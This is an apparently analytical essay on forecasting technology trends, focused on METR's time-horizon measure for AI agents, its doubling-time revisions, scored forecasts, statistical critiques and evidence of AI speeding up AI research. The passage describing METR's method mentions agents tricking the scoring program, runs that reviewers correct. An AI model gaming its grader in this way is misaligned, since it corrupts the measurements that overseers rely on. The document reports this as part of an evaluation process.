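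Other tests have had mixed results. Tsai and colleagues found 25 studies that checked trend forecasts on held-out data, and S-curves were the most common type of method. One S-curve, the Gompertz, gave the best forecasts of fuel-cell patents. For organic light-emitting diodes, a simple method designed for very short records was more accurate than two S-curves. In a study of two welding techniques, an S-curve gave the best forecasts for one and a standard time-series method gave the best for the other. Most of these tests score forecasts of the next few years, so a curve can score best even if its ceiling is badly wrong.

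Henderson reports that Christensen concluded from his studies of disk drives that S-curves gave companies little guidance on the limits of individual components, which often improved dramatically and unexpectedly. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), Christensen found that newcomers gained their advantage by arranging components in new ways, not by inventing better ones. A curve fitted to a component's performance would miss that kind of change.

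### Whether, and when

The six features carry some information about whether a trend is in trouble. Clock speeds and disks had most of them, and tape had almost none. Aircraft speed, which was not used to make the list, had a close limit and a cost penalty for going past it. But one feature alone is almost no evidence of trouble. If each of the six had an independent 30% chance of seeming to be present in a healthy trend, 88% of healthy trends would show at least one, and 26% would show three or more.

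If 80% of trends about to break show three or more of these features, a forecaster who started with a 30% probability of a break and then counted three should move to about 57%. That is a bigger change than a typical retrodiction produced for a trend at a tenth of its ceiling, which gave 37%. The 80% and the 30% are guesses, though, and the features overlap. A trend near a physical limit also tends to need more researchers, so counting both features partly counts the same thing twice.

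The guesses are probably too favorable, because most of the list comes from trends already known to have broken. Anyone who tries to explain why clock speeds stopped rising will find a part that couldn't improve, and hindsight makes it easy to see that leakage mattered and wires didn't. The false alarms are also a biased sample, since people enjoy retelling predictions that failed and forget the cautious ones that came true. A fair test would need someone to fill in the table today for a few dozen trends that are still going, then leave it unchanged for 15 years.

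These features are much less reliable for predicting when a trend will end. The formula for years left was accurate to within about two years for perpendicular recording but off by more than 30 years for optical lithography. Dennard's group described the leakage problem in print about 30 years before it stopped clock speeds from rising. The rising cost of chip research has been a valid warning sign since the 1970s. Changes in what buyers want may show up only a few years before a trend ends, as they did with Concorde.

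This is because each date depends on a quantity that people can change or don't know, such as how large a lens can get, how much heat a customer will put up with, or how much more a company will spend. A forecaster can still use the list to decide how far to trust a trend line. If a limit is three doublings away and nobody can name a number in it that might change, a forecast that needs five doublings should not rely on the past record, however well the trend line fits. If engineers can name several such numbers, the same limit is a reason to widen the forecast's range rather than to date the end of the trend.

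## The time-horizon trend for AI agents and its record so far

A time horizon is an estimate from a statistical model, whereas the number of transistors on a chip or the price of a solar panel can be found directly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress this difference in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* when they compare METR's chart with Moore's law. The trend's record therefore depends partly on how METR measures time horizons, and METR has changed its set of tasks twice since 2025.

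### How METR measures a time horizon

From January 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Most come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds and none takes more than 30 hours. A program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then works in four steps:

1. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with about four attempts per task. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. For 29% of the tasks METR had no reliable times and used an expert's estimate.
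2. An AI agent, meaning a model connected to software tools, attempts each task several times, usually six to eight. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program, and correct the result.
3. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length, giving less weight to each task in a large family.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

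METR writes the curve as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). (This curve describes one agent at one date. It doesn't bear on whether time horizons will follow an S-curve over the years.)

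Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes. These figures imply a shallow success curve, with a slope β of about 0.6. On that curve, the model has an 81% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour one.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a lot. For example, METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

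### What the measure leaves out

Time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, in the hours those tasks take people. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a 12-hour time horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 12 hours. The measure covers only part of agent autonomy.

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Most real jobs depend on earlier conversations, familiarity with a codebase and other people's opinions of the result. A two-hour task for METR is therefore one that a new hire, not someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. METR also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude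 across economically valuable tasks.

Naam argues that the gap between the benchmark and real work is very large. He compares figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work with time horizons he infers from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks. At 80% success, the inferred time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure the inferred horizons, so some of the gap may come from Naam's conversion of index scores. Naam also lists the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible for anyone.

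If time horizons double every four months, a fixed gap of a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would lag the benchmark by only about 20 months. But Naam also reports that the gap is widening, which would mean that real work follows a slower trend. His evidence for that covers only June to October 2026 at OpenAI.

A time horizon also doesn't show where in a task agents fail. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every hour of work, its 80% time horizon would be about a third of its 50% one, or nearly four hours for Opus 4.6. The measured figure was 70 minutes. One explanation is that agents become more reliable after the start of a task, which would help them on long projects. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) looked for this in METR's records of individual runs and found no evidence of it, though its test assumes that long tasks begin much as short ones do.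 A simpler explanation is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, as GPT-5's results suggest.

### A doubling time that kept getting shorter

METR first estimated in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) broke the record up by year in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* and found faster growth in the later part. METR revised its estimates in January 2026, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the new figures with 95% confidence intervals.

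| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 up to August | about 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
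| METR, November 2026 | up to GPT-6 Astra | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The faster rate comes from models released since 2023, and new tasks do not explain most of the speedup. The January suite kept 155 of the 170 original tasks and added 73. On the new suite, the doubling time for the whole period was 196 days, and the original estimate of seven months (about 213 days) is inside the new confidence interval.

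The interval for those models ends at 161 days, and the interval for the whole record starts at 162. The whole record includes the years since 2023, so growth before 2023 must have been slower than the 196-day average. This looks like an upward break in the trend, since later measurements have not returned to the old rate.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, gives the latest estimate. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the suite.

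The update found much weaker results on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result is hard to interpret without knowing how many evaluations designed by people the staff would have found useful. The second is better evidence of a gap because it compares models with people.

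The difference probably comes from training. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check success at once. A choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong. The time-horizon trend is therefore a trend in checkable work, and a good record there is little evidence about other kinds of work.

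METR's original chart showed a doubling every seven months, and the four-month figure came with the later revision. Both press reports wrongly attribute the four-month figure to the original chart. Someone who learned about the trend from these articles would think that its growth rate had been constant from the start, when it had nearly doubled.

### How the forecasts did

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published one of the few forecasts precise enough to score. On 14 January 2026, she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. She extrapolated the long-run trend from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours, then raised the result because recent growth looked faster.

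Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours. Extending the long-run rate over that time would have given 6.5 hours. In March, Cotra wrote that she now expected time horizons of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure them.

The table compares these forecasts with the November result, counting a working week as 40 hours. In rows that name a rate, the forecast extends that rate from a leading model of the time to 20 November 2026.

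| Forecast | Time horizon in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| METR's original 7-month doubling, from GPT-5 in August 2025 | 10 hours |
| January 2026 revision, rate since 2019, from Opus 4.5 | 18 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 (median, for the end of the year) | 24 hours |
| January 2026 revision, rate since 2023, from Opus 4.5 | 35 hours |
| **METR's result, November 2026** | **about 40 hours** |
| Ten-fold growth a year, from Opus 4.5 | 50 hours |
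| Cotra, March 2026 (for the end of the year) | over 100 hours |

The original rule's prediction was about four times too low after 15 months. Cotra's January median was too low by a factor of about 1.7, and the result fell at her 80th percentile. Her March guess looks too high by a factor of at least 2.5, unless a model released since then is far ahead of GPT-6 Astra. She had raised her forecast more than fourfold because of one striking measurement, but her January forecast was closer.

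The rate since 2023 gave the best forecast. METR published that rate in January, so its success doesn't depend on hindsight. But the same revision also gave a slower rate since 2019, and *METR time horizons now 10x year* based the faster rate in its title on models released since 2024. Starting from 2019, 2023 or 2024, the same data give forecasts of 18, 35 or 50 hours, and nobody could have known in January which to use. The November figure also comes from a different task suite, so a difference of a few hours between it and a forecast means little.

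*METR time horizons now 10x year* also forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on computing power. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

Forecasts of faster growth failed too. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote that very fast progress might have brought an eight-hour time horizon by then, but GPT-5 had reached just over two hours. In *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) put GPT-5's 80% time horizon at 25 minutes. One curve in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published that April, was superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. A reply in the thread pointed out that this curve had an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Two months after that date, Opus 4.6 had reached only about 70 minutes.

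### Testing the shape of the curve

METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. This was the weakest grade of test, because METR only fitted curves to data it already had.

Epoch AI, a research group, ran a held-out test a year later in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight curves to the logarithm of the time horizon for models released up to January 2024 and scored them on later models. It then repeated the process, adding one model at a time to the fitted data. The main score was the typical error over the next six months. Epoch AI did the same for its capability index, a set of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

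Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, including METR's. The best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. WeirdML showed no speedup, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

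This is good evidence that the trend broke, but weaker evidence about which curve to extend. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, so a forecaster at the test's first starting date could not have fitted a separate line to them. Epoch AI held out the later data but chose the two-line curve after seeing that data. It also found that several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so it could not determine a growth rate.

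None of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling, and five of them can only accelerate, so the test could show whether growth had sped up but not whether it was about to stop. The test also spans only six months, or about one and a half doublings at the rate since 2023. Over so short a period, an S-curve far below its ceiling would look the same as an exponential.

METR does not fit S-curves, because growth has not slowed and small changes in the data would move the ceiling enormously. Results from 2026 show the risk of fitting one. An analyst who fitted a logistic curve in December 2025 and concluded that its midpoint had already passed would have put the ceiling at ten hours at most, since the midpoint is half the ceiling and Opus 4.5 had reached five hours. Opus 4.6 passed ten hours within three months on METR's central estimate, and the November result was four times as high.

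### Too few long tasks

For most of 2026 METR's suite was too easy for the models it was measuring. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. The January suite had 19 that took longer. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least once and four reliably, which left few tasks that could be used to measure how much better the next model was.

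METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a twelvefold range equal to more than a year of progress at the rate since 2023. The interval includes the 6.5 hours that the old trend predicted, so this measurement alone could not show that the trend had sped up. The count of long tasks solved and the results from other models were better evidence.

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its page listed three recent models without estimates, including GPT-5.5. METR says it can't evaluate every release, and that its list is not a full record of the best models. Because the trend is so fast, missing one leading model can hide several months of growth.

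One difficulty in adding longer tasks is that each must be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because many people could share them. Cotra notes that a bug that takes an hour to fix is hard to divide, whereas a month-long software project can usually be split among several people working at once. She wonders whether the concept of a time horizon starts to break down at several weeks of work. One of her colleagues has proposed instead measuring how long a large team would take.

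### How the analysis changes the numbers

Because few long tasks constrain the fit, the time horizon depends heavily on the analyst's choices. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.6's, a gain of five percentage points in success near the 50% point lengthens the time horizon by 40%.

In March 2026, METR tested several other ways of calculating time horizons. In one test, it gave Opus 4.6 a perfect score on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, yet its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only by making the whole curve shallower, which moves the point of 50% success to longer tasks. METR also corrected an error that had made all its curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%.

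Descriptions and solutions were public for about 15% of the tasks in the suite. Without those tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because they included four machine-learning tasks on which it had done much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. If so, the drop shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Estimates are more common for long tasks, and the tasks with the longest listed times are probably there partly because someone overestimated them, which makes the best models look better than they are. METR tried to correct for this by adding noise, measuring the effect and extrapolating back to zero noise. This gave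 Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 7.6 hours, or 5.3 hours on private tasks alone. METR warns that both figures are very uncertain, and most alternative estimates stayed inside the original interval.

After an AI's first run on a task, further runs usually add little information. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, as METR's formula assumes, the runs would all succeed or all fail for about 60% of AI-task pairs. The actual share was 83%.

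### Steps of unequal size

Under METR's formula, every tenfold increase in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with item-response theory, a statistical method used in many school exams that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Using results from 26 AIs, they replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take with a flexible curve.

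The curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is not much harder for AI systems than a three-minute one. Elsewhere it is close to a straight line. Moving from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both cover the same distance on METR's chart. The new model was tested by leaving out whole families of tasks, fitting it to the rest and predicting the missing results. Its central score was better than that of the baseline, an improved version of METR's formula, on all 12 measures of error.

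The largest changes are for models with time horizons of two to 15 minutes, mainly from the period of GPT-4, which METR puts at about four minutes. In that range, progress would look faster when measured in hours than when measured in ability. But when Nguyen and Fithian plotted their ability estimates directly, after a suitable change of scale, the points almost matched METR's original time horizons. METR's formula had in effect smoothed out the difference in that range. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they think the chart may track general software ability better than it tracks hours of human work.

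That distinction will matter for longer tasks. If difficulty rose more steeply with length beyond 30 hours, the time-horizon trend would slow down even if AI ability kept growing at the same pace, and it would speed up over any range where difficulty barely rose with length. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why the relation between length and difficulty should stay straight.

### Errors in the level and errors in the rate

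A forecast needs a starting point and a rate, and the data support the rate much better. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, which widened the confidence intervals for the time horizons by 14%. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one professional and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In every variation, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

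An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time, because it only moves the line up or down on a logarithmic chart. If all the human times were 2.3 times too long, correcting them would lower every point by 1.2 doublings and leave the slope unchanged. Forecasts of when agents will reach a given task length would move back by four to five months at recent rates. The correction would matter more to an employer deciding what to hand over to an agent today, since a time horizon of a full working day would shrink to a single morning.

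An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test and has asked METR for the data to check. Stronger people finish faster, so if so, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short for a typical expert. If a task recorded as ten times longer than another were really 12.6 times longer, time horizons would be doubling about 10% faster than METR estimates. If the strongest professionals had mostly done the short tasks, the true growth would be slower than METR's estimate.

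## How far the time-horizon trend can be extended

METR's data determine the growth rate of time horizons more precisely than their level, so a forecast depends mainly on whether that rate will last. The table applies the six questions from the clock speed, disk and coal plant cases to time horizons.

| Feature | Time horizons of AI agents, late 2026 | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit close | no known ceiling in hours | no |
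| Part that can't improve | work that needs judgment may improve more slowly | doubtful |
| Depends on another trend | growth in computing power | yes |
| No successor ready | AI already helps with the research | no |
| Inputs outgrow the economy | spending on computing more than doubles each year | yes |
| Buyers want something else | revenue is growing fast | no |

The forecast depends heavily on whether the doubtful entry counts. Under the rough numbers used earlier for this list, a forecaster who starts with a 30% chance of a break moves to 57% after counting three features. Counting only two lowers the chance to about 10%, because four in five failing trends would have shown at least three. The list can't settle the question when one debatable entry changes the result this much, so the entries need a closer look.

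The formula for years left can't be used because no ceiling in hours is known. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), points out that artificial general intelligence would have an "infinite" time horizon, since it could finish tasks of any length that people can. The trend could therefore end by levelling off or, unlike a trend in transistor counts, by shooting up towards infinity.

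### Money, chips and a run of techniques

Computing power is the input that most resembles chip research in the history of Moore's law, but it has to grow much faster. Between 2018 and 2025, the computing power OpenAI used for research grew a little over threefold a year, nearly the same rate as time horizons. If each dollar buys about 40% more computing power every year, sustaining that growth requires spending to grow about 2.4-fold a year, or tenfold in under three years. The share of the economy that goes to chip research would take almost 60 years to rise tenfold.

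For now, customers are helping to pay. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he had data for. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises. Revenue growing at those rates can cover the spending, but this growth is a much younger trend than the one it supports.

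The supply of successor methods looks better for AI than it did for disks. Developers first made models larger, then moved to reasoning models and expanded reinforcement learning. Each new method arrived before the gains from the last had run out. METR's original paper warned that training models to act as agents could give a one-time boost, after which growth would slow. METR thought a lasting speed-up was more likely, and growth has been faster since then.

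Nothing suggests that buyers are losing interest, but governments could stop the trend. New laws helped to end the fall in the cost of coal plants, and a pause in AI development would end the time-horizon trend even if there were no technical limit. Forecasts of fast progress usually assume that nobody imposes a pause.

### If compute slows down

Whether the trend really depends on compute, and how strongly, is the subject of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their argument has four steps:

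1. A model's time horizon depends on A × C, where C is the compute used to train it and A measures how efficiently the algorithms use that compute.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. In symbols, dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ, where E is the compute spent on experiments and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.
3. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate.
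4. If C and E both grow at the rate g, the time horizon grows at γ(1 + λ/β)g, where γ is the percentage rise in time horizon for each 1% rise in A × C.

Everything that multiplies g is constant, so halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of time horizons. To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. On logarithmic axes, one common slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after an adjustment for how much data each model had trained on. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. The researchers call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

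OpenAI projects that growth in its compute spending will slow from about 2028. Under that projection, the time horizon would reach one month of work in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

Both dates now look too late. The paper assumed a steady seven-month doubling time, but two months later METR's revision showed much faster growth since 2023. A one-month time horizon is about 167 working hours, roughly two doublings above the November result of about 40 hours. At the current rate, models would reach it around July 2027, so a slowdown in 2028 would not delay it.

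Time horizons also sped up without faster growth in compute, which counts somewhat against the theory, because it leaves out researchers' labour and so doesn't allow such a speed-up. The new training methods may simply have raised γ, in which case a compute slowdown would still slow progress, or something else may now drive progress.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but people used to do nearly all of the research. AI may now be doing a good part of the research that improves AI. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a news site's summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data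 on benchmarks, compute and headcount.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered when the speed-up began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

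The public part of the evidence is one measurement, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this drop may occur because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

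Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the central claim. METR took no payment and disclosed awkward facts about itself, including that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

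A ratio such as "1.9 times as fast" also depends on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has steps of equal size, as the Celsius scale does, and that without such a measure nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall. If points on the index are easier to gain near the top than lower down, part of the speed-up comes from the index. It is equally possible that they are harder to gain near the top, in which case the index understates the speed-up. Anthropic's benchmarks are also running out of hard questions, which would hide progress.

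How far the trend can be extended also depends on whether the record shows faster growth or a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone fit a one-time jump with Claude Mythos and an unchanged growth rate otherwise, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. Disk density also jumped when laser-assisted recording arrived, and two years of data were too few to show a new growth rate.

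Time horizons don't yet show a doubled pace. METR's baseline for Anthropic falls within the period when time horizons were already doubling about every 131 days. At twice that pace, they would double about every 66 days, but METR's November figure is about 110 days. The comparison is loose because the November trend covers public models from all developers and averages over a longer period. Even so, the data don't support applying the Anthropic result directly to the time-horizon trend.

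### How strong the feedback is

Progress can keep accelerating without extra compute only if a chain of effects holds. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides this chain into three links and judges how much METR's findings support each.

| Link | Davidson's reading |
|---|---|
| Better models do more research labour | much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour means more total research effort | stronger, but compute for experiments could still become the bottleneck |
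| More effort produces better models | a little stronger |

The second link matters most. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a lab with unlimited labour and fixed compute might soon run out of useful work for that labour. Davidson thinks that a doubled pace without faster compute growth refutes the strongest version of this view, in which extra labour hardly helps, but leaves open a version in which the bottleneck appears later. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "still could go either way".

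In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubled pace to estimate how much labour AI would have to supply. She took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from training compute and better algorithms. If each contributes half and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

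If labour and compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, the rate of discovery depends on √(labour × compute). With compute unchanged, a two- to threefold increase in that rate requires a four- to ninefold increase in labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's guess to about tenfold. Anthropic staff report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

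A tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with what AI can't yet do. If AI made some of a researcher's work instant and left the rest unchanged, the instant part would have to be 90% of the work to produce that speed-up. Kwa, who also works at METR, discusses the strict version of this limit, in which work other than coding caps the gains from faster coding. If half of research were not coding, instant coding could at most double a researcher's output. METR reports that AI can't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, and models showed weak judgment in its November tests.

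At least one assumption must be wrong. AI may be speeding up the judgment work too, by letting researchers try ideas and drop bad ones quickly. Labour may matter more than compute, in which case a smaller speed-up would be enough. Or the pace may have risen by less than a factor of two. If it rose to 1.4 times the old pace, and algorithms contribute half of progress, the same calculation gives a rise in labour of only (1.8)², or about threefold.

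Even weak feedback makes a large difference to long forecasts. Suppose that the next doubling takes 3.6 months, and compare three cases.

| Each doubling takes | Doublings after one year | Doublings after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| the same time | 3.3 | 10 |
| 10% less time than the last | 3.8 | no limit |

In the last row the doubling times form a geometric series, 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 and so on, which sums to 3.6/0.1, or 36 months. The time horizon would therefore become infinite after 36 months, though in practice something would slow the growth before then. After one year the three cases are less than one doubling apart, so a year of new data would barely separate them. The logistic curve posed the same problem, except that here the rival curve bends upwards.

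### A worked forecast

Farmer and Lafond's error formula for a random walk with drift can be used to estimate roughly how far a simple extrapolation of the trend can be trusted. A doubling every 3.6 months is 0.83 doublings a quarter. This example assumes 12 quarters of data and a typical quarterly shock K of 0.5 doublings.

Three steps between leading models allow a rough check on K. Compared with what the steady rate implies, time horizons grew by 0.1 doublings more from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, 0.6 more from there to Opus 4.6, and 0.9 less from there to the November result. Adjusted for the length of each step, the typical quarterly shock is about 0.47. With only three steps, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.7. Some of the scatter is also measurement error. If METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was too high, that alone would explain both the jump and the later shortfall.

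For one year ahead, the expected growth is 4 × 0.83 = 3.3 doublings, or a factor of 10. The typical error is

0.5 × √(4 + 4²/12) ≈ 1.15 doublings,

which gives a range of 4.5-fold to 22-fold. Starting from 40 hours, the middle forecast for late 2027 is 400 hours, or ten working weeks, and the range runs from about 180 to 900 hours.

For three years ahead, the middle forecast is 10 doublings, with a typical error of 0.5 × √(12 + 12²/12), or about 2.5 doublings. Growth within that error would be between 190-fold and 5,600-fold. The middle forecast for late 2029 is a time horizon of about 41,000 hours, or 20 working years, with a range of roughly 4 to 110 working years.

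These ranges are too narrow. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the actual squared errors were about twice what the formula gives, which would raise the three-year error to about 3.5 doublings. The starting level is also uncertain, which matters more for the one-year forecast. Finally, the formula assumes that the underlying rate stays constant.

### The chance that the rate changes

The age rule, T/(T + t), gives a starting estimate. For time horizons, the choice of start date affects both T and the growth rate. The last column below starts at 40 hours and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

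| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Chance it lasts one more year | Chance it lasts three more years | Time horizon in late 2029 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 89% | 73% | 1 working year |
| 2023 | 131 days | 80% | 57% | 7 working years |
| 2024 | 3.6 months | 74% | 49% | 20 working years |

The most dramatic forecast is based on the shortest record. The first row is also generous, because growth has already sped up once since 2019 and it is unclear under the rule whether a speed-up counts as the end of a trend.

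The 2024 row gives a roughly even chance that the rate lasts three years. If we guess that there is a 30% chance that the pace halves after 18 months and a 20% chance that it doubles then, the middle forecast barely moves, at 9.9 doublings, but the range widens from 7.5–12.5 doublings to about 6.8–14. The wider range runs from a time horizon of two working years to one of more than three hundred. Swapping the 30% and the 20% moves each end by about one doubling at most.

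METR also cannot test forecasts of time horizons as long as a working year. It would need a suite of tasks that take people a year, and paid people to do them.

### Those who expect it to continue or steepen

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has shifted its forecasts the most. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as before, or about 80% of a doubling on a log scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up that large in November below 4%. They expect AI to replace whole research staffs in 2027, and they now see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

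They estimated when AI would replace research staff by extending several trends. The recent rise in models' "research taste" gives the second half of 2027, the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and the speed-ups that its staff report give mid-2028. Several of these trends rest on data from one company over the past year or so, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

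Their earliest date, a median of February 2027, comes from a different method. They ran their existing model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up, which the model had given a very low probability. It is fair to update a forecast on surprising news, but these runs were chosen to fit the present, so their fit adds no evidence that the model is right about 2027. Adding a second condition, a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, made the forecast slower. Lifland and colleagues say they don't yet know why the model went wrong.

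Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She expects some compounding because better models speed up researchers, who then build better models sooner. Davidson, reading the same report, is less confident than the AI Futures Project that this loop will sustain itself, but he says fully automated research would probably make progress two to three times faster even if the loop doesn't.

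### Those who expect levelling, or doubt the measure

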